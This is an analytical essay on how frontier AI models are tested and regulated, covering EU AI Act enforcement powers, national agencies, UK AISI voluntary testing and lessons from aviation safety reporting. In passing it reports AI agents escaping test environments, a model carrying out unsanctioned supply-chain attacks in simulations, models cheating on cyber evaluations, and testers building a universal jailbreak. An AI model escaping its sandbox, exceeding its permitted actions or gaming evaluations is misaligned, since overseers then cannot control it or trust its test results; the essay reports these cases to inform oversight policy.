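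Suppose the developer in the pathogen example sells its model in Europe. Under Article 89, the office can monitor whether the developer follows the rules, and companies that build products on the model can lodge a formal complaint. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers, so a customer cannot use it to report a breach of those duties. An engineer at the developer can report anonymously through a separate channel.

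Article 90 lets the scientific panel send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, but the alert does not oblige the Commission to act.

The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model after consulting the Board. The Commission can also hire independent experts to do the evaluation.

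Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined, so the request is effectively a stop order. The Commission can demand safety fixes only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal has no such condition. Read literally, the article lets the Commission remove a model on less evidence than it needs to demand fixes. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires officials to choose the mildest measure that works.

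*Article 101*, published by the European Commission, allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

| Step | Whom the Act names | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | AI Office | The Commission can make a formal request |
| Alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | Not applicable |
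| Demand for information (Article 91) | Commission | Fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office runs it; Commission demands access | Fine |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Commission | Fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | National authorities enforce payment |

The Act does not specify who within the Commission must approve each decision. The Commission's 27 members act together, but they can delegate routine measures. In *AKZO* (1986), the Court of Justice allowed a single commissioner to order an inspection of a chemicals company. In 1994 it annulled fines on a PVC cartel because the Commission had not properly authenticated the decision, and held that commissioners must together approve both the ruling and its reasons. A fine on an AI developer therefore needs the whole Commission's approval, while one commissioner or a senior official could probably sign a demand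 for information. An order to withdraw a frontier model is hard to call routine, although the Commission might treat it as routine in an urgent case.

### What has applied since August 2026

Developers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to investigate and fine them since 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For models already on sale before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

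In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, postponing many rules for high-risk AI systems but leaving Articles 88 to 94 and 101 unchanged. It also put the AI Office in charge of most AI products that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. For these products, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal offices and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

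The Act provides no power of entry or daily penalty for the underlying models. Officials could inspect OpenAI's offices in Europe over ChatGPT, but not over the model that runs it. This distinction may not last, because although the amendment lets the office use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, those purposes include enforcing the rules on models.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the European Commission's procedure for models. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's powers did. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, with all the access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests. When the Commission assesses an outside expert's independence, it considers the expert's contracts with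 any developer over at least the previous twelve months.

Article 5 of these rules gives the Commission a power that the AI Act's articles on models do not mention. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, even if it has not opened proceedings. Parliament and the member states wrote interim measures into the EU's 2022 laws on online platforms and digital markets, but here the Commission put them into rules that were supposed to cover only the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Under the EU treaties, rules of this kind may not add to the law they implement. The Commission could answer that Article 93 of the Act already lets it restrict a model and that Article 5 only describes how to do so quickly. That is a fair answer, but a developer facing such an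 order would certainly dispute it.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The office sent its first requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. In one set, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

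Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the July amendment, a company need not answer a simple request about an AI product. Article 91 has no such category for models, and a developer that ignores a request risks a fine under Article 101.

In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents' escapes from test environments that summer. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the office acted on the scientific panel's advice. Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quoted unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson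 told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information". The Commission had not opened proceedings, ordered either company to do anything or fined them.

The case may depend on whether the Act applies. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The weakness in this argument is that an escaped model has not been put on the market. The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks that stem from their development. A court would still have to reconcile that duty with the exemption, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement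 test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open.

### Why the office sits inside the Commission

In June 2023 the European Parliament instead proposed an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with its own legal personality, though with mostly advisory and coordinating tasks. Giving an independent body the power to ban models would have faced a long-standing obstacle in EU law.

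In the 1950s the High Authority, which ran Europe's coal and steel market, delegated the running of a subsidy scheme for imported scrap metal to two private bodies in Brussels. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker billed under the scheme, sued, and in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) the Court of Justice annulled the decision ordering it to pay. The judges held that an institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to make economic policy, because that would upset the balance the treaty had set between the institutions.

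Lawyers have applied *Meroni* to EU agencies ever since, but the Court relaxed it somewhat in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12, 2014). After the financial crisis, the EU let its securities agency, ESMA, ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. Britain argued that this gave an agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because ESMA could act only against cross-border threats to financial markets or stability that national regulators had not dealt with adequately. ESMA also had to consult other authorities first, and its bans were temporary.

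An EU agency could therefore probably issue stop orders for AI models if a law defined the danger precisely and made the orders expire. Letting an agency act where "necessary and appropriate", as Article 93 puts it, would be much riskier. The Commission does not have this problem because it is one of the institutions the treaties set up to exercise discretion. Reorganising some of its own staff was also quicker than building an agency.

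ESMA, an EU agency, can also investigate and fine companies. It supervises credit-rating agencies, and in 2019 it fined three companies in the Fitch group about €5 million. When ESMA suspects a breach, it must appoint an independent investigating officer who has never taken part in supervising that company. The officer sends findings to ESMA's board, which decides without the officer. The AI Act has no comparable procedure.

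### Investigator, prosecutor and judge

Companies have complained about the Commission's mix of roles since it began enforcing competition law in the 1960s. Its officials gather evidence against a suspected cartel and draft the charges. After the company replies, largely the same officials draft the decision, and the commissioners vote on it without having heard the company themselves.

Wouter Wils, a Commission lawyer who later became one of its hearing officers, analysed the risk of bias in 2004. He thought people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and that officials who have spent years on a case want to justify the effort. They may also want to show that the authority is active. An AI evaluation team that has spent months trying to break one model could develop the same biases.

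The Court of Justice has never accepted that combining these powers is unlawful in itself. In *Ziegler v Commission* (2013), a Belgian removal company pointed out that the Commission had investigated and judged a cartel of which it was also a victim, because the cartel had raised the price the Commission paid to move its own staff. The Court replied that the Commission is not a tribunal and that independent judges review its decisions.

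That defence depends on how closely judges review the Commission's decisions. The European Court of Human Rights accepted Italy's system, which is similar to the EU's, in *Menarini*. Ten weeks later, in December 2011, the Court of Justice decided *Chalkor* and *KME*, which concerned cartels among makers of copper tubes. The companies argued that the lower court had deferred to the Commission instead of examining the case afresh. The Court of Justice held that EU judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the conclusions. They cannot use the Commission's discretion as a reason to avoid an in-depth review of the facts and the law. They also have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can replace the Commission's figure with their own.

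The companies still lost, and the judges added that a company must raise its own objections because the court does not reexamine the whole file on its own initiative. Unlimited jurisdiction also lets judges increase a fine. In 2007, EU judges slightly raised one of BASF's cartel fines.

Judges have used these powers against the Commission. In 2022 they annulled a fine of nearly €1 billion on the chip maker Qualcomm, partly because officials had not kept proper records of meetings with other companies. They also annulled a €1.06 billion fine on Intel because of errors in the Commission's economic analysis. But the Intel case was slow, with the final ruling coming in 2024, 15 years after the Commission imposed the fine.

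The Commission has also added checks of its own. It appointed its first hearing officer in 1982. Hearing officers work outside the competition department and report to the competition commissioner. They run the oral hearing, settle disputes about deadlines and access to the file, and tell the commissioners whether the company could defend itself properly. They do not decide whether the company broke the law. After the Commission lost three merger cases in court in 2002, it created a chief economist's team and panels of officials who test a case team's conclusions without having worked on the case.

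### Whether AI developers get the same protection

Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction to review fines, as it has in competition cases, so *Chalkor* and *KME* should apply in full.

The procedure before the decision offers developers less protection. The July rules do not provide for an oral hearing or a hearing officer. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to reply in writing, on at most 50 pages plus annexes, whereas a company in a cartel case gets at least four weeks and can ask for a hearing. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* that a March draft offered developers only 14 days to reply. If the developer and the office disagree about access to documents, the Commission decides.

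Developers can see the documents cited in the charges, with business secrets removed. Only their outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file, and even they can't see the office's internal documents. These limits matter when a developer disputes a test. If the office has made the developer turn off its logs, the developer depends on the office's records to learn what the testers did, and its own engineers, who know the model best, may not see all of them. The rules for AI products could end up similar. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft that also limits file access to outside advisers.

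A developer has less protection against a stop order than against a fine. Article 94 applies the procedural rights in EU product-safety law, which guarantees only ten working days to respond, and no chance to respond beforehand if the matter is urgent. The Commission can issue the order without opening formal proceedings. The July rules give a right to see the file only to a company that faces a fine, so a developer that does not face one would have to rely on the general right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Unlimited jurisdiction does not cover stop orders, so a court can annul an unlawful order or suspend it while the case continues, but cannot replace it with a milder one.

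The rules also allow testers to take part in the decision. The engineers who break a model's safeguards can help draft the order against it, which American law would forbid in a formal case. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel as evaluators, so an expert who pressed for an alert could then run the test that confirms it.

EU judges might object if a panel member had called for a model's withdrawal before testing it, and the developer could cite *August Wolff v Commission* (2019). In that case, the Commission had restricted a hormone cream on the advice of the EU's medicines committee. The committee's lead assessor worked for the German regulator, which was fighting the manufacturer in court over the same cream. The Court of Justice annulled the restrictions. It did not ask whether the assessor was actually biased, because a legitimate doubt about impartiality was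 enough.

The Commission could fix most of this without a new Act. It could extend the hearing officers' role to AI cases, hold oral hearings and assign decisions to staff who did not do the testing. The evaluation unit has 36 people, so the last step would need technical staff from elsewhere in the Commission.

### Spain: one agency for most tasks

Spain has the closest national equivalent, the Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), which falls under the digital ministry. Its tasks, set by a royal decree of August 2023, include advising public bodies and companies, inspecting AI systems and imposing penalties.

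A decree alone was not enough to establish penalties, because Spain's constitution requires a statute for them and the AI Act leaves member states to write the penalty rules for most AI systems. In March 2025 the government approved a draft law that would make AESIA the default enforcer, with other regulators covering areas such as banking and elections. The draft would also allow the authorities to withdraw an AI system temporarily after a serious incident, such as a death.

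AESIA cannot use any of these powers against a frontier model, because Article 88 gives that authority only to the Commission. Since the July amendment, it cannot use them against products such as ChatGPT either. Its powers now apply mainly to systems that companies build on another developer's model, such as a recruitment tool.

AESIA's procedure contains a safeguard that the AI Office lacks. A general Spanish law of 2015 requires public bodies to assign the investigation and the decision in a penalty case to different units. An AESIA inspector may therefore propose a fine, but someone else has to impose it. This separates the two roles without a second agency. However, the rule applies to penalties, and an order to withdraw a system is not necessarily a penalty.

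### South Korea: an institute tests and a ministry orders

South Korea separates testing and advice from enforcement. Its AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute, studies risks, tests models and advises on policy. In July 2026, Schwab and colleagues found no enforcement powers at the AI Safety Institute.

The Ministry of Science and ICT holds the power to give orders under a framework law on AI, in force since 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, send officials to the company's offices and order the company to stop or correct the violation.

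The penalty for disobeying is at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is negligible for any frontier developer. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and said it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths, during that time. The grace period was still in effect in early December 2026. Because ignoring the ministry's orders costs so little, having a separate institute does not protect a developer from much.

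The two bodies are also more closely linked than they appear. The framework law puts the institute under the science minister, who also promotes South Korea's AI industry, and the ministry oversees the research institute that houses it. If an engineer at the institute finds a dangerous flaw, the minister, to whom the institute answers, decides what happens next.

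## What happens to testing when the tester can punish

South Korea's fines are too small to give a developer much reason to hide anything from testers. The EU's fines, or an order to withdraw a model, might well be enough. Opponents of giving UK AISI such powers say that developers are open with it because it cannot punish them. Supporters answer that a developer can shut out a powerless tester as soon as the results become awkward. There is some evidence on both claims.

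### How a voluntary test works

UK AISI and CAISI test closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, under agreements that the developers can leave. Many of these agreements are memoranda of understanding, which normally create no legal duties. UK AISI signed a new memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. CAISI has agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, but Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the description of them from its website in May without explanation.

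AI developers can give testers more than they give customers. According to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

Testing a frontier model takes weeks. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes a process that starts with automated questions and tasks, which take one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results look worrying, staff spend another week or two trying by hand to draw out what the model can do. For the most serious findings, experts attack the model for several weeks, and the institute may compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. A developer that grants access ten days before launch therefore rules out the most thorough tests.

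The system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, briefly describes one 2026 test. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. UK AISI could not confirm that the final set worked, because the version it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI launched the model without that confirmation, though it reported that the final version blocked the serious attacks other outside testers had found.

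OpenAI covers all of this in four sentences of the system card. The institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and publishes only selected results, as techUK (2024) explained. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to a column in the Indian newspaper Mint.

UK AISI sometimes publishes results that a developer would dislike. On 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. In July it and CAISI published a joint assessment showing that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models at hacking. Testers do not need the developer's goodwill to assess a model like Kimi K3, because anyone can download its weights.

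### What a developer might stop giving

A developer that cooperates by choice can share information that lawmakers would not think to require. Its engineers can explain which filter caught an attack, or mention a strange result that nobody asked about. If the testers could order the model off the market, the company's lawyers would probably check each answer and send only what the law required.

Developers would also hesitate to lend staff to such a body, and the body would have to keep those people out of cases about their employer. This would do limited harm to UK AISI, because it hires people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as its own employees, many of them for less pay than they earned there.

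Narayan defended the present arrangement to MPs on 8 July, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said he knew of no country outside the United States that got models before release because a statute required it. Britain, he said, got them from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI because its institute was good at the work, and he wanted to judge any new mechanism by whether it kept that access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, later gave MPs a similar explanation, crediting "trusted relationships", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

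This is good evidence that a tester's skill helps it gain access, but weak evidence that powers would drive developers away, because Narayan had no tester with powers for comparison. The EU's AI Office could not compel anyone until 2 August. Even in Britain, developers may cooperate partly to avoid the binding rules that ministers have talked of since 2024.

### Access refused, late or narrow

The voluntary system had gaps from the start. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the promises companies made at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. The committee wanted the next government to name the developers that refused, according to Wired-Gov.

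At the July hearing, the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard raised the GPT-5.5 fault and said that UK AISI had only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a shortened testing period. Narayan denied that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. He accepted that the institute could not stop a release.

The September interruption went further. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* reported that Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1. The request to wait for an American review came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes an official giving the reason as "Because they’re American companies". *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*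 (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. Narayan was confident about testing the current generation, but told The Indian Express that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

These cases show that voluntary access is fragile, but not that it fails because findings are unwelcome. The companies were responding to their own government, and a British statute would have subjected Anthropic to conflicting demands from two governments without ensuring that it followed the British one. The public record also seems to contain no case of a developer cutting off UK AISI over a bad result. The institute had access when it found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos, but Anthropic was free to decide what to do about the findings. Hatheway (2026) objects to this arrangement in *The White House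 Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

American events in 2026 count against the argument that a tester's power to punish discourages companies from cooperating. The department that contains CAISI took Anthropic's models offline in June, which should have made the company warier of American testers than of British ones. Yet in September ITPro reported that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to American testing bodies but not to the British institute. Fear of the American government seems, if anything, to have increased its testers' access. Access is weak evidence of candour, though, because a company can hand over a model while its engineers volunteer nothing.

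### Companies that report on themselves

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has cut penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared facilities that used this policy with others that did not. They found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the agency had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed.

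But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that companies using the policy mostly disclosed minor offences, such as failing to file paperwork. An AI developer could likewise report a late form but stay quiet about an agent that had escaped.

### What pilots tell NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after a controller cleared them to approach. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

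The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, set up a scheme in 1975 for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could ground them, so the FAA paid NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

NASA staff remove the name from each report and send the identifying slip back to the pilot. An FAA regulation prohibits the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes, which the scheme does not cover. The FAA may still learn about the event from radar and find that the pilot broke a rule. It will then waive the fine or suspension if the pilot:

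- reported to NASA within ten days
- broke the rule inadvertently
- did not show a lack of qualification or competence
- has no other FAA violation in the previous five years

NASA has received about two million reports, including roughly 100,000 a year recently. It warns that researchers cannot use the totals to tell how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report. Some reports probably come from pilots who suspect that radar has already caught them.

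Denmark provides a better before-and-after comparison. In 2001 its parliament required air traffic controllers to report incidents, protected them from punishment for what they reported and made it an offence to breach their confidentiality. Controllers had filed about 15 reports in the year before, and they filed 980 in the first year of the new system. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose only to 40 to 50, so most of the increase came from less serious events. The new duty to report must also explain part of the increase.

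Denmark's aviation regulator oversaw that scheme, so involving a regulator need not silence people if the law limits how it can use the information. Similar evidence comes from American airlines, many of which run a programme in which an FAA inspector sits with airline and union representatives on the committee that reads employees' reports.

### What carries over to AI developers

NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report that a very capable model had escaped from a test would point to one of about five companies, even if staff removed the names. The closest AI equivalent would be a reporting channel for individual engineers, who are numerous enough to stay anonymous, at least at the larger developers.

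Companies can also use leniency differently from pilots. In 2007 the FAA did too little with a candid report from Southwest Airlines, which disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let the planes keep flying after accepting the disclosure under a programme that spared companies from fines. Two inspectors complained to Congress, and the airline eventually paid $7.5 million.

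Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has proposed a rule for companies that resembles NASA's. According to Piper Alderman, regulators could not impose penalties based on what companies must report to certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. They could still investigate independently and punish what they found that way.

Such a rule would protect developers from fines but not from orders blocking the sale of a model, which they probably fear most. Being unable to sell a new model for two months could cost far more than a fine, and no sensible legislature would tell a safety body to ignore a dangerous model because its maker had been honest about it. The FAA likewise grants pilots no waiver when their reports reveal incompetence. Even with immunity from fines, a developer that suspects its model is dangerous would still have a reason to keep quiet.

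### Accident reports in court

American law also protects the work of accident investigators. The National Transportation Safety Board finds the probable cause of air crashes but cannot punish anyone, and Congress has barred lawyers from using any part of its reports in a lawsuit for damages. But courts apply the bar to the board's conclusions and usually admit its investigators' factual reports. Investigators can testify about what they saw, but not about who was at fault.

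The bar protects airlines and manufacturers in private lawsuits but leaves the FAA free to act on a crash report, and the FAA must answer the board's safety recommendations within 90 days. Congress could protect AI evaluations in the same way, so that a developer would not refuse a test for fear of helping people who later sued it. Victims could not use the testers' conclusions in court, but they could still use the logs.

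English courts do not follow this rule. After a passenger died in the crash of a vintage Tiger Moth, the Court of Appeal held in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014) that his family could rely on the official accident report, even though the transport secretary warned that witnesses might become less willing to help investigators. No study appears to have shown that witnesses did become less willing, but few people seem to have studied the question.

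### Making a developer hand over a model

Most of the legal difficulties of testing a model disappear if the developer consents. If a statute compels access, the developer can resist in several ways, some of which work better in Europe than in America.

The Fourth Amendment protects American companies from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court took his side. An inspector can get a warrant without suspecting a company of anything, if a neutral plan selected the company for inspection. Inspectors need no warrant in a few closely regulated industries, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four (liquor, guns, mines and junkyards) and refused to add hotels. It is unlikely to add AI laboratories. A statute should therefore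 let a developer put its objections to a judge before any penalty for refusing an inspection applies.

Testers rarely need to enter a building because they can query the model remotely. A demand for access therefore resembles a subpoena, which American courts enforce if the agency has authority, the request is specific enough and the material is relevant. A subpoena normally covers what a company already has. Building an interface for testers or switching off logs is extra work, so the statute should require it explicitly. The British committee that called for an AI bill wants evaluators to have "meaningful access", in the words of the Society for Computers & Law. Drafters would have to say whether that includes safeguard details, the final configuration and a minimum number of weeks of access.

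Trade secrets are property under American law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it promised to keep a pesticide maker's data confidential and then disclosed it. The government owed nothing for data that companies submitted after Congress had warned them it could be disclosed, because they had accepted that condition in return for permission to sell. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Court limited this reasoning to hazardous products, which arguably include frontier models. An AI statute should spell out beforehand what officials may publish. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code.

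American companies cannot refuse a test on the ground that it might incriminate them. Corporations have not been able to claim the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate the employee. An engineer can still refuse to answer questions that might expose them personally to prosecution. Australian companies cannot claim the privilege either, but under English law companies can, unless a statute removes it.

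EU law gives companies a limited right against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a company under investigation must supply documents and answer factual questions, but does not have to admit the breach that officials must prove. The AI Office can therefore demand logs and ask when a safeguard failed, but it cannot make a developer confirm that the failure broke the AI Act.

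The European Court of Human Rights drew a related line in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996). Government inspectors had compelled Ernest Saunders, the former head of the drinks company Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors read his answers to a jury. The court found that this violated his right not to incriminate himself, but said the right does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents or a blood sample. A model's weights fit that description well. Its answers fit less clearly because they don't exist until testers prompt the model, but producing them doesn't require any person to confess.

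The privilege against self-incrimination is therefore a small obstacle to testing and a larger one to making staff explain the results. In response to *Saunders*, Parliament stopped prosecutors from using most answers that company inspectors had compelled. An AI Act could include the same limit.

### When a test becomes evidence

A developer can fix a flaw after seeing one successful attack. An official who wants to stop the model because of that attack may have to defend the evidence in court. In a formal American hearing, the agency must show that its case is more likely true than not, as the Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). If a fine goes to a jury, stricter rules on expert evidence apply. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the judge considers whether anyone has checked the method, how often it errs and whether other experts accept it.

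EU courts allow officials to act before science has settled a question. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), judges upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific committee had not found an immediate risk to people. They also ruled that officials cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk and need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow.

In its 2024 account, UK AISI listed weaknesses that a developer's lawyers could use to challenge its findings. It considered the science too young to certify a system as safe and warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Other AI models mark many of the answers, and experts usually try each attack scenario only once. In 2026 the institute also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations and that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable they appeared.

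Most of this makes it hard to prove that a model is safe. A stop order needs proof of danger, which is easier to get, since one working recipe for a pathogen shows that the model can produce it. The dispute would then be about questions such as whether the recipe would help a novice and whether a customer could have obtained it. Testers sometimes retrain a model or build software around it to find the limit of its abilities, and a developer can fairly say that its customers cannot do that. The order would also have to concern the version on sale. If an official had tried to block GPT-5.5 over the six-hour jailbreak, OpenAI would have answered that it had since changed the safeguards, and UK AISI could not have proved that the changes had failed.

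Courts have handled secret tests before. When New Jersey drivers challenged a breath-testing machine, independent experts examined its source code. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's supreme court accepted the machine's results on condition that officials changed parts of the software and handed over calibration records. American food and drug law has a simpler safeguard. A company may request part of the sample that officials tested and run its own analysis.

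For AI, the equivalent would be the prompts and logs. If the body disclosed them, the developer could train its model to refuse those exact prompts, which would ruin the test for later use. A body that issues orders would probably need to keep several sets of prompts and disclose one in each contested case, perhaps only to outside experts bound to secrecy. It should also have different staff repeat the attack on the current version of the model before anyone signs an order. A body that only advises can skip most of this, so enforcement would make some tests slower and more expensive even if developers cooperated as fully as before.

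### How to tell whether enforcement chills cooperation

Since August 2026 the same developers have dealt with UK AISI, which cannot punish them, and the EU's AI Office, which can. If the power to punish makes developers less cooperative, UK AISI should get new models earlier and in more depth, and should hear informally about problems that the AI Office learns of only through formal requests. If the AI Office gets as much access and information as UK AISI, or more, the argument for denying UK AISI that power becomes much weaker. The comparison is imperfect, because the White House has interfered with British access and the AI Office's evaluation unit is small.

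Useful measures would include:

- the number of days between access and release
- whether testers receive safeguard details and the final configuration
- the share of incidents that a developer reports before anyone else discovers them
- how many people leave developers to join the testers

Incident reports are probably the most revealing, because a company can comply with every access demand and still withhold bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the escapes of summer 2026 themselves, and the AI Office then questioned them about what they had disclosed. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, it will be worth comparing the detail and speed of the companies' next disclosures with those of the last ones.

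Denmark could measure the effect of its law because someone had counted the reports from the year before. UK AISI has three years of records of when developers gave it models and what they let it see. It could publish the totals without naming companies, ideally before Parliament changes its powers.

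## Advising ministers while regulating companies

The power to punish developers could change what an AI safety body tells ministers, as well as what developers tell the body. Ministers want technical advice on what a model can do and how sure the testers are. They also want policy advice on how much risk the country should accept and what the law should require.

Suppose testers give a laboratory task to two similar groups of 100 untrained people. Four people succeed in the group using a search engine, and 12 succeed in the group with the model's help. The testers can tell a minister that the model tripled the success rate, and other scientists can repeat the trial. But no trial can settle whether 12 is too many, because that depends on what else the model is good for, such as finding new drugs, and on how to weigh the patients it might help against the people an attacker might kill.

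UK AISI's November letter to Burnham was mostly technical. In the passages LBC quotes, staff wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, that this is speeding up, and that it is highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI without people. They did not recommend a law in those passages. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Burnham proposed the guardrails himself and set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

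Technical advice always involves some judgement. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Testers who wait for ten successful attacks before reporting a danger are guarding more against false alarms than those who report after one. IBTimes UK expects UK AISI to propose international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, so the institute will soon have to deal with this in public. If those standards include a pass mark, setting it will be a policy decision, even though specifying how to run the test is technical.

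### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, with researchers informing the decision. If the pass mark for a safety test is too strict, people lose a useful model, and if it is too loose, they face a danger they did not choose. Voters can remove a minister who gets that balance wrong but not an engineer, and being good at breaking models doesn't give anyone a better claim to decide which risks other people should accept.

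Ministers are not ideal judges either, because they may prefer growth now to avoiding a disaster that would probably happen under a successor. The committee proposes openness as the remedy. According to SCL's summary, companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, how to challenge them, and who acts when a company breaches them.

MPs heard that AI companies currently set their own safety thresholds, which differ, and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Even OpenAI has argued that democratically accountable standards would be better, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, which adds that rich companies can afford compliance more easily than others.

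The committee's list of ten gaps begins with missing definitions of acceptable harm. If Parliament gave UK AISI the power to stop dangerous models without defining "dangerous", the institute's staff would set the country's risk threshold case by case.

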